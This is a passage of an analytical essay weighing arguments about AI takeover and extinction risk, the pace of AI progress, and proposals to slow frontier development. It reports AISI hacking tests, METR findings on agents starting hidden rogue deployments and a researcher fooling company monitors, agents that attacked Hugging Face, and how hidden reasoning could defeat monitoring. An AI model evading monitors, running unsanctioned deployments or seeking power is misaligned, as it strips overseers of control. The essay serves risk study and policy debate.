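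In the other picture, which is closer to Naam's view, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many. Sending a spacecraft to the moon takes mines, furnaces, instruments and fuel as well as intelligence, and each generation of tools depends on the one before. If combustion engines had vanished from the world of 1950, growth would have stopped no matter how clever the engineers were. On this view, machines will surpass people at one skill after another over decades or centuries, and growth will continue at roughly its familiar pace.

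History so far fits the second picture better. Human power has grown enormously in the last 20,000 years, though human brains haven't grown. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. A defender of the first picture can answer that arithmetic was never the skill that mattered, and that growth will take off when machines surpass people at planning or running research. The historical record can't refute this, because no machine had those skills in that period.

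Both pictures are about growth, but taking power doesn't require growth. People who stage a coup take over the existing army rather than build a new one. Similarly, a system that would need ten years to build its own factories might need much less time to deceive or bribe the people who run existing ones. So the many-bottlenecks picture is a good reason to doubt that an AI in a data centre will suddenly have new kinds of weapons, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could misuse existing ones.

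Grace's version of the many-bottlenecks argument starts from the claim that human success is collective. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in present-day America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of millions of other people who shared and accumulated their discoveries. On this view, an AI as smart as one human would get very little from its intelligence alone, and one twice as smart as any human wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

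Grace also doubts that intelligence usually beats other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from world domination. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. She argues that humans differ enough in skill for comparisons between people to be informative. The best and worst chess players, for example, are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which by the Elo formula means odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of the best player.

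Chess also illustrates the disagreement, which is over how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, so skill decides nearly everything. A grandmaster can give a beginner an extra queen and still win, but can't win with only a king. A superintelligence would start with very few resources. How much it would need to win depends on how much better it is than its opponents, and no one can measure that in advance.

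### Headroom, trust and ownership

Some tasks have little *headroom*, Grace's word for room to improve on human performance. A superintelligence can't beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and it can't design a fork that is twice as good. Contests are different because the value of a skill depends on the opponent's skill. Grace expects AI to have plenty of room to beat unaided humans in contests, but also expects opponents to catch up. Superhuman prosecutors would face superhuman defence lawyers, and customers would soon become more resistant to better advertising.

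AI systems are also at a disadvantage because employers can't verify their goals. Where mistakes are expensive, this gives employers a reason to choose people or simpler tools, even if an AI system performs slightly better. Human workers can invest their wages or use them to gain influence, but the proceeds of an AI system's work mostly go to its owners. An AI that can't own property, vote or hold office will also find it hard to accumulate power by ordinary means.

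These restraints work best against systems that follow the rules. Ownership doesn't stop a capable hacker from using someone else's computer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July hadn't been granted access. Distrust also protects people only while they act on it. A company that gives its agents broad permissions because its competitors do has given up much of that protection, even if it distrusts the agents' goals.

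### Copying, speed and coordination

The main reply to Grace's point about collective success is that AI systems can work together too. She accepts much of this, and guesses that they will be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained one system can run hundreds of thousands of copies.

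If 100,000 copies of an AI system each thought ten times as fast as a person and worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of 4.2 million people. They could finish three years of labour by 100,000 people in about 26 days. The Manhattan Project would still have taken them much longer, because they would have had to build huge plants and wait for these to produce uranium and plutonium. Even so, comparing an AI workforce of this size to a lone genius is misleading.

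Grace points out that a group of AI systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while one as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The outcome also depends on how much AI labour serves the systems' own goals, and most of it might go to the tasks that people assign. Suppose AI does 10% of the world's cognitive work and 1% of that goes to gaining power. That is only 0.1% of the total, but if the world's cognitive work equals that of a billion people, it is equivalent to a conspiracy of a million. Such a conspiracy might not stay secret, because every copy of an AI system needs computing power that somebody pays for and could audit.

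Copies of an AI system need a way to communicate and compatible goals in order to cooperate. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that neither condition is hard to meet, but the agents' plans were poor, and good coordination would not make a bad plan succeed.

### Breaking into simulated networks

Hacking is the best-measured ability that would help an AI gain power. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests it in two ways, one of which is "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to exploit a single weakness to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but by spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

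AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | not solved |
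| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not solved |

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports the earlier version's result, and AISI reports the others. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the improvement from three successes to six, but the newer version also solved a range that no model had solved before. AISI notes that its estimate of what AI can do can change with a later version of the same model, even without a new release. More capable models have come out since these tests in May.

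According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI qualified its results by noting that the testers explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to vulnerable networks. The tests therefore measure how well the model can attack a network it already has access to, not whether it can escape a developer's control or choose a useful target.

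With a 60% success rate, an attacker that tries to break into ten similar networks has a 99.99% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent, but only a 0.6% chance of getting into all ten. Criminals usually need only one success, because any victim will do. A system that tried to overpower a country would be closer to needing all ten, because it would have to take control of many different organisations and keep it while people disconnected machines, restored backups and looked for the culprit. Success at breaking into company networks on the ranges is good evidence that AI can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that AI could take over a society.

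### Escaping notice inside an AI company

METR's Frontier Risk Report looks at an earlier stage of a takeover. In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. The report covers what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

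METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. But according to the report, they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. In the terms used above, they could perhaps have got some resources, but not lasting freedom from correction.

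The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, which are the skills a hidden takeover campaign would need most. METR also knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent took drastic action to gain long-term power.

A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so companies can read it. That gives defenders a big advantage, which they could lose if developers switched to models that reason at length without writing anything down.

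METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, but that forecast covers only escape from one company's control. An escaped system would still have to survive after people found out about it, and then gain control over the things people need. METR reported no evidence of an AI that could do this in 2026.

### Extinction is harder than control

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that simple mathematics shows how difficult it would be for AI to cause human extinction.

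The size of the human population gives sceptics a reason to doubt that an AI could cause extinction. A disaster that killed 99.9% of the world's roughly eight billion people would be far worse than anything in history, but it would leave about eight million survivors, spread over many countries and climates. To cause extinction, an AI would have to find nearly all of those survivors too. It would also be killing the people who maintain its power supply and make its chips, so it would first need machines that could replace them.

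A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the report, objects that control would come first, and that an AI with control over a population can take as long as it likes. It could order some people to act against others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. The eight million survivors are an obstacle only if they are free to hide and rebuild.

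This reply seems right, but it assumes that the AI already has control, so the difficulty becomes explaining how the AI would gain it. RAND's question is therefore a good test of scenarios in which AI kills everyone all at once. It is less relevant to whether people could permanently lose control of their future, which would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

### Losing influence without a fight

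Grace also doubts the usual argument about AI because it seems to apply equally well to corporations, which pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and put profits above human flourishing. Yet few people think corporations will end humanity. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, and that they depend on other people as customers.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI would remove this restraint. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems can't run without people. As AI replaces human work, that dependence disappears. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and each one does just what its user asks.

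The economy is the simplest case. Payments for labour make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere. A company that insists on human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, so individual managers can't stop the process by being careful. Kulveit and colleagues also include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so falling wages would be a very late warning.

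States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue already need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have even less reason to respond to its citizens, and protest would lose much of its force. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that badly damaged the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, ideas that are ruinous for people can still thrive.

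Governments could respond by taxing AI and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them. They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, where people stay rich but have less and less say, from *absolute* disempowerment, where they can't afford land, energy or food because AI businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from how society integrates AI, not from how the systems are designed.

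*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could be interrupted, because chips, power lines and research budgets depend on stable countries and paying customers, and mass unemployment could bring bans, unrest or a collapse in demand long before people became powerless. People can also still vote while the process is under way. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did successfully for decades. But many countries did eventually regulate that industry heavily, so the example is better evidence that companies can delay regulation than that they can prevent it permanently.

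Gradual disempowerment does not fit the Success premise well, because it may involve no system with bad goals and no resistance to overcome. It is better treated as a separate route to a similar outcome. It also makes a hostile takeover easier, because a misaligned system does not have to seize functions that people have already handed over.

### How large a lead?

The outcome of a conflict depends on how far the misaligned system is ahead of the best AI that defenders have and can trust. Defenders may lag because they wait for safety checks or rely on public releases. How much a given delay hurts them depends on how fast AI is progressing.

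Suppose defenders are always six months behind the system but have 20 times its resources, and the system's odds of winning equal its advantage in skill divided by 20. Real conflicts don't follow such a simple rule, and what counts as "twice the skill" depends on the scale used to measure it, but the example shows the direction of the effect.

| Skill doubles every | Skill advantage from a six-month lead | System's chance of winning |
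|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 7% |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 12% |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 29% |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 76% |

The outcome depends on the defenders' resources at the slower rates of progress and on skill at the fastest rate, where a sudden takeover by a single system becomes plausible. Slower progress also gives people more time to notice failed attempts to gain power and learn from them. Grace argues that if AI took several decades to become most of the world's cognitive labour, people would by then have had long experience with such attempts.

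But time helps only if defenders use it and their own AI is really on their side. If every leading system has learned the same unintended goal, the defenders' AI may fail just when it is needed, and a short lag won't protect them. The 20-to-1 advantage can also disappear. If people gradually handed over control until the two sides had equal resources, a system with only the 1.4-fold advantage in the top row would win 58% of the time instead of 7%.

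## Does the case for caution need exponential progress?

Exponential progress would make caution more urgent, but most versions of the argument don't depend on it. MIRI wants to halt superintelligence research, and none of its main points depends on a growth rate. It holds that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely have goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, that building such a system would be lethal, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it. MIRI also expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches the human level, but if it took 30 years instead, all five points could still be true.

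Slower progress gives people more time to prevent a catastrophe, but how much more depends on how far today's systems are from dangerous ones. That distance is often missing from arguments about growth curves.

### Three paces over the same distance

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some level above today's best model on a scale like the Epoch index, and progress starts at 15 points a year. In one future, the pace doubles every two years. In another, it stays at 15 points a year. In a third, it keeps falling, to half its starting value after two years, a third after four and a quarter after six. The pace in this third future is 15 / (1 + t/2) points a year after t years, so the total gain is 30 × ln(1 + t/2) points, and capability grows with the logarithm of time, as sceptics hope.

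| Pace of progress | Danger 33 points away | Danger 100 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 1.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Constant | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Falls as 1 / (1 + t/2) | 4.0 years | 54 years |

The shape of the curve matters much more for a distant danger than for a near one. If the danger is 33 index points away, the fastest scenario reaches it less than two and a half years before the slowest. If it is 100 points away, the gap is half a century. As a rough rule, METR's time horizon doubles every five index points, so 33 points means tasks about a hundred times as long, and 100 points about a million times as long.

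The slowest future also assumes that the slowdown starts today. If progress continued at 15 points a year for two more years before slowing, it would cover 30 of the 33 points to the near threshold in that time. It would reach the threshold after about 2.2 years, hardly later than with no slowdown.

So anyone who rejects caution because of diminishing returns must also argue that the danger is still far away. That is hard to support because nobody knows where on the index the danger begins, and it may begin at different points for hacking and long-term strategy.

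### What a slower pace changes

The most obvious difference is how much time there is for research and lawmaking. If a government takes three years to pass a law and start enforcing it, the law comes too late for the near threshold in two of the three futures. It comes in time for the far threshold in all three, but by only about six months in the fastest. Speed matters relative to how quickly people can react, so progress that seems slow to a software engineer may be very fast for a parliament.

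Pace also affects how much people can learn from failures. If a company releases a new model every six months, the model that reaches the far threshold would be about 23 points better than the previous one with accelerating progress, 7.5 points with constant progress, and 0.3 points with slowing progress. With small steps, developers can find a fault in a model that is too weak to do much damage and fix it before they build a stronger one. After a 23-point step, what they learned from the previous model may no longer apply. The leader would have the same advantage over a rival, or over defenders, who are six months behind.

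Progress can be fast without being sudden, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with weapons. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions, so people had generations to get used to them. A nuclear chain reaction either happens or it doesn't, so nobody could practise on a slightly worse atomic bomb. If AI is more like guns, weaker systems will cause serious problems before the most dangerous ones exist.

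The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects this kind of gradual progress. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. The four-year doubling would be a clear warning. But gradual progress can still bring superintelligence sooner, because if weaker AI already speeds up research, the acceleration starts earlier than it would if AI only began to help at the human level. Christiano is also worried despite expecting gradual progress. *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that in November 2026 he thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

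The pace of progress doesn't affect whether superintelligence is possible. It also doesn't affect most of the Goals premise, because training can go wrong in the same ways whenever it happens. A human grader who gets 30% of questions wrong rewards deception as much in 2060 as in 2027. Extra years help only if researchers use them to find better ways of training and checking AI systems.

### Do diminishing returns remove the danger?

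In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, the neuroscientist Christoph Hartmann (2023) argues that limits on AI progress remove much of the case for caution. He names five: computing power, algorithms, data, the slow pace of real-world experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. Any one of them is enough to end exponential growth, so a forecaster who expects it to continue has to rule out all five. Hartmann concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of an extremely intelligent person who has all human knowledge in their head. In his view, this lowers the risk and gives people more time to adapt.

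There are two separate claims here, that growth will slow down and that it will stop near the human level. The second, which is about feasibility rather than pace, would reduce the danger more if true. A commenter on the essay agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to level off far above human ability. Hartmann's best support for a lower limit is his argument from data. He says a genius who grew up in the rainforest would know a lot about plants but wouldn't suddenly discover quantum physics. This is a good reason to expect AI to need experiments in physics or medicine, but a weaker one in mathematics and programming, where a system can generate problems and check its own answers.

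Hartmann also supports caution. He wants people to monitor AI, regulate its use and change laws, and says we should be very careful with AI but not avoid it at all costs. He sees diminishing returns as a reason to prefer mild measures to drastic ones.

Thorstad counts only very fast growth as an intelligence explosion. In one model he takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad notes that a quantity doubling every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. But a thousandfold gain in 20 years would still be an extraordinary change within one career. His doubts matter more for deciding which causes to fund first. He says that belief in the singularity helped shift charitable money from global health toward preventing an AI catastrophe,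 and a donor who expects decades of gradual progress has less reason to make that choice this year.

*Why are we worried about ASI* makes a blunter objection, complaining of a bait and switch. It says that when asked what worry remains without an intelligence explosion, people list smaller problems, much like those of other technologies, which society can deal with in normal ways.

Some of the remaining risks are large. A misaligned system could gather power over years, and people could gradually give up control without any attack. Still, the objection is right that anyone who worries about these slow routes needs to explain why courts, regulators and product recalls, which work on many slow problems, wouldn't work on AI. The best explanation is that these remedies require people to notice the problem while they still have the power to fix it. People might not notice if a system hides its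 aims, and they may lose the power to fix the problem once they have handed most of society's work to AI.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each belief combines a direction with a speed and scale. A person can consistently accept all three directions but doubt all three speeds. Such a person would expect the same dangers later, and would probably choose different measures against them.

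### Ten times as fast, with no explosion

Ord gives a simple example of how progress could be dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. Progress would follow the same curve as before, but ten times faster.

This applies even to a curve with severe diminishing returns. In the slowest future above, progress takes 54 years to cover 100 points. A constant tenfold speed-up cuts that to 5.4 years, less than the 6.7 years needed at a steady 15 points a year. So even if sceptics are right that every gain is harder than the last, it doesn't follow that there is plenty of time.

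Ord worries that AI would speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. If safety research, company decisions and public understanding also became ten times as fast, a tenfold speedup in AI progress would do little harm. AI may well help with safety research, but it won't make elections ten times as frequent. Ord also worries that a single misaligned AI that works on its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. That danger depends on AI doing the research, and would exist even if the research were slow.

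The hypothetical tenfold speed-up in this example would be dangerous, but it is far more than the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic.

### Carlsmith's six factors

Another way to test how much timing matters is to assign probabilities to the premises. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 as the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

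| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
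| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%.

Only the first factor is mainly about timing. If we became certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the total would rise to about 8%. If we instead became certain either that they are hard to align or that people couldn't contain them, it would rise to about 13%, because each of those factors is now 40%.

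That calculation leaves out the effect of pace on the other factors. Fast progress gives developers less time to solve alignment and defenders less time to prepare. If fast progress raised both 40% factors to 60%, and feasibility by 2070 were certain, the total would be about 18%. If slow progress cut both factors to 20% and left feasibility at 65%, the total would be 1.3%. Most of that difference comes from how people use the time rather than from the date.

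Some critics think that multiplying so many stages makes any risk look small, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Few people like to give probabilities close to 100%, so arguments with more steps tend to get lower totals. Six steps at 90% each come to only 53%. Listing the steps needed for a good outcome instead reverses the bias. If six things had to go right, with an 80% chance of each, humanity's chance of success would be only 26%.

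A related mistake is to treat the stages as independent. Two claims with a 50% chance each have a joint chance of 25% if they are unrelated, but 50% if they are always true or false together. If alignment turned out to be very hard, it might also be more likely that companies were careless and governments weak, so the later probabilities should be higher once we assume the earlier stages have happened. Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities for this reason, so his multiplication is valid. But people may not raise the fifth probability enough after imagining that four alarming things have already happened.

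The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. An independent route with a 5% chance, such as the gradual loss of human influence, would bring the total to nearly 10%. None of this shows that the true figure is high, because a sceptic can also argue that some of the factors are much too large.

People close to the research now give higher probabilities over shorter periods. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger adds that his company does not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgement, like Carlsmith's factors, but his concern is alignment, which extra time could help with.

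### Can slowing down handle an explosion?

Smith doubts that extra time would help in the case people fear most, an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, he argued that if some level of AI is enough to start one, halving the pace of progress would only postpone it, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He cites the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation gives such a large advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Smith thinks slowing down might work if progress is steady, because alignment research could catch up. In an explosion, he expects alignment research to fall behind at once and the superintelligence to decide its own alignment.

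The threshold example supports part of this. The next table shows what happens if governments halve the starting pace, from 15 points a year to 7.5, and the pace then changes as before.

| Pace of progress | Danger 33 points away | Danger 100 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 1.6 years becomes 2.7 | 3.5 years becomes 5.0 |
| Constant | 2.2 years becomes 4.4 | 6.7 years becomes 13.3 |
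| Falls as 1 / (1 + t/2) | 4.0 years becomes 16 | 54 years becomes about 1,570 |

The same restriction delays the far threshold by a year and a half when progress is accelerating and by nearly seven years when it is constant, so slowing down adds more time in the scenario where people already had more.

But an extra year helps more when time is short. A third year may let researchers finish work they would otherwise have abandoned, while a 55th adds little. Any delay also comes before the intelligence explosion, while people still do the alignment research. If the first self-improving systems pass on their goals to their successors, how well people have aligned those first systems matters a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used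 it for alignment. He offers no calculation, and nobody has shown that a year or two would be enough.

Smith also treats slowing down as a uniform cut in speed, but a rule can target the feedback loop. Amodei later proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to work on the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency could extend the wait and safety work would be exempt.

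The effect of such a rule depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. With rounds of six months, adding 90 days cuts the number of rounds per year from 2 to about 1.3. If rounds ever shrank to 10 days, adding 90 would cut them from 36 a year to fewer than 4. If each of those rounds doubled capability, a year's growth would fall from tens of billions-fold to about 13-fold. The rule therefore has little effect on slow progress but a severe one when rounds are short. It also rules out infinite capability by any fixed date, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because the gain per round could keep growing and a company might avoid the wait by making each new model only a little more capable than the last.

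Vinge's argument about competition still applies, because a country that ignored this rule could pull ahead. But training frontier models takes huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers, which makes cheating harder than with most software.

The rest of Smith's argument supports caution even without an explosion. He isn't sure that an explosion would be more dangerous than the present pace, or even that people could tell the two apart. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and he expects it to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also notes that people tend to adopt a technology rapidly once it is worth using. If so, smooth progress in capability could still have sudden effects on society.

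### What a delay costs

The fifth premise, Remedy, is that caution would lower the risk without causing unacceptable harm. Delay would cause real harm if AI's benefits are large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must lower the risk of catastrophe to justify the deaths it would allow. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would cause 400 times as many deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 400, or 0.25 percentage points.

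On Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, a year's delay would have to remove a twentieth of the risk to be worthwhile. If the total risk were only 0.1%, even eliminating it wouldn't justify a year's delay on these terms. The required reduction is smaller if we also count future generations, and larger if the likely catastrophe is less deadly than extinction. A delay that people waste isn't worthwhile at any level of risk, because it doesn't reduce the risk.

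The pace of progress matters most to the case for an immediate pause. If superintelligence is 54 years away, a pause this year would have nearly the same drawbacks as it would if progress were faster, but would probably remove much less risk. People would have decades to prepare anyway, and many of today's findings might not apply to the systems that eventually prove dangerous. Amodei similarly thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents, whereas current models are worth studying. Slow progress therefore greatly weakens the case for an immediate pause, but not the case for audits or safety research, which have far smaller drawbacks.

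A delay might also let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is one reason Amodei (2026) rejects a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

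According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, which would ruin makers of small custom models. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. But the law would then not cover smaller models that people can download and modify, some of which may also become dangerous.

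### Measures for an unknown pace

Nobody knows which future is coming, so a good measure should work in several. *Quickly, There's No Time* calls a plan bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

The mildest of the 2026 proposals passes this test fairly easily. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They said it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, and asked for the option to gain time. Preparing to slow down is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. If progress turns out to be slow, society will have paid for monitoring technology it didn't urgently need.

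Some proposals go further and set capability checkpoints. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't give values for these thresholds. OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to prove their safeguards before they cross each new threshold. Companies would reach checkpoints more often if progress were faster, so nobody would have to forecast how fast AI will improve.

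Checkpoints work only if somebody can judge whether a model is safe. A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every checkpoint. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what Amodei thinks the extra time should be used for, including better tests and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Without progress on these, a checkpoint would either approve models without a meaningful check or block them with no clear end.

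Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research on the next model's capabilities.

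These steps are small. At 15 index points a year, six weeks of progress comes to less than two points. But the steps show that a leading company can slow down, at least briefly, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

Some critics think even Amodei's proposed laws are too weak. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he simply asserts that good operations and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks very small. If aligning a superintelligence needs a scientific breakthrough, applying today's methods more carefully may never be enough.

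In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer pause. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes their plan to stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make *inference-only chips*, which can run existing models but aren't practical for training. People would keep the AI they already have, so they would give up less during the pause. Stopping production also prevents companies from stockpiling training chips and racing ahead when the pause ends.

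By the rough calculation above, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points, or half of Carlsmith's original estimate, to be worthwhile. The required reduction could be smaller, because today's models would still provide some of the benefits. Such a pause makes most sense if the danger is near and the research needed to avert it will take many years. If progress is already slowing and the danger is decades away, a pause would give up a great deal to gain time that people would have had anyway.

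Governments have adopted none of these measures as law. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. At 15 points a year, eleven weeks is about three points of progress, or nearly a tenth of the way to the nearer threshold.

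## What evidence would settle the disputed premises?

Two sides in a dispute can make progress by naming, in advance, a question whose answer would change their minds. Forecasters call such a question a *crux*. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, looked for cruxes with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. They found some, but none that would bring the two sides much closer by 2030.

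### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and two subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

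| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
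| Chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Not all of the small shift came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

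The two groups gave nearly the same answer on whether broadly superhuman AI will arrive this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These correspond roughly to the Pace, Goals, Success and Remedy premises. Progress in many AI capabilities, which takes up much of the public argument, didn't look like a strong crux for either group.

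The study's definition of catastrophe makes the gap look wider than it might otherwise be. It counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. If eight billion people lived comfortably under AI systems they could no longer control, that wouldn't count. The last row of the table covers more outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, and there the groups nearly agree. (It also covers a much longer period, so we can't tell which change matters more.)

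Sceptics who thought catastrophe unlikely did not always oppose caution. One thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Why a crux closes so little of the gap

The best crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

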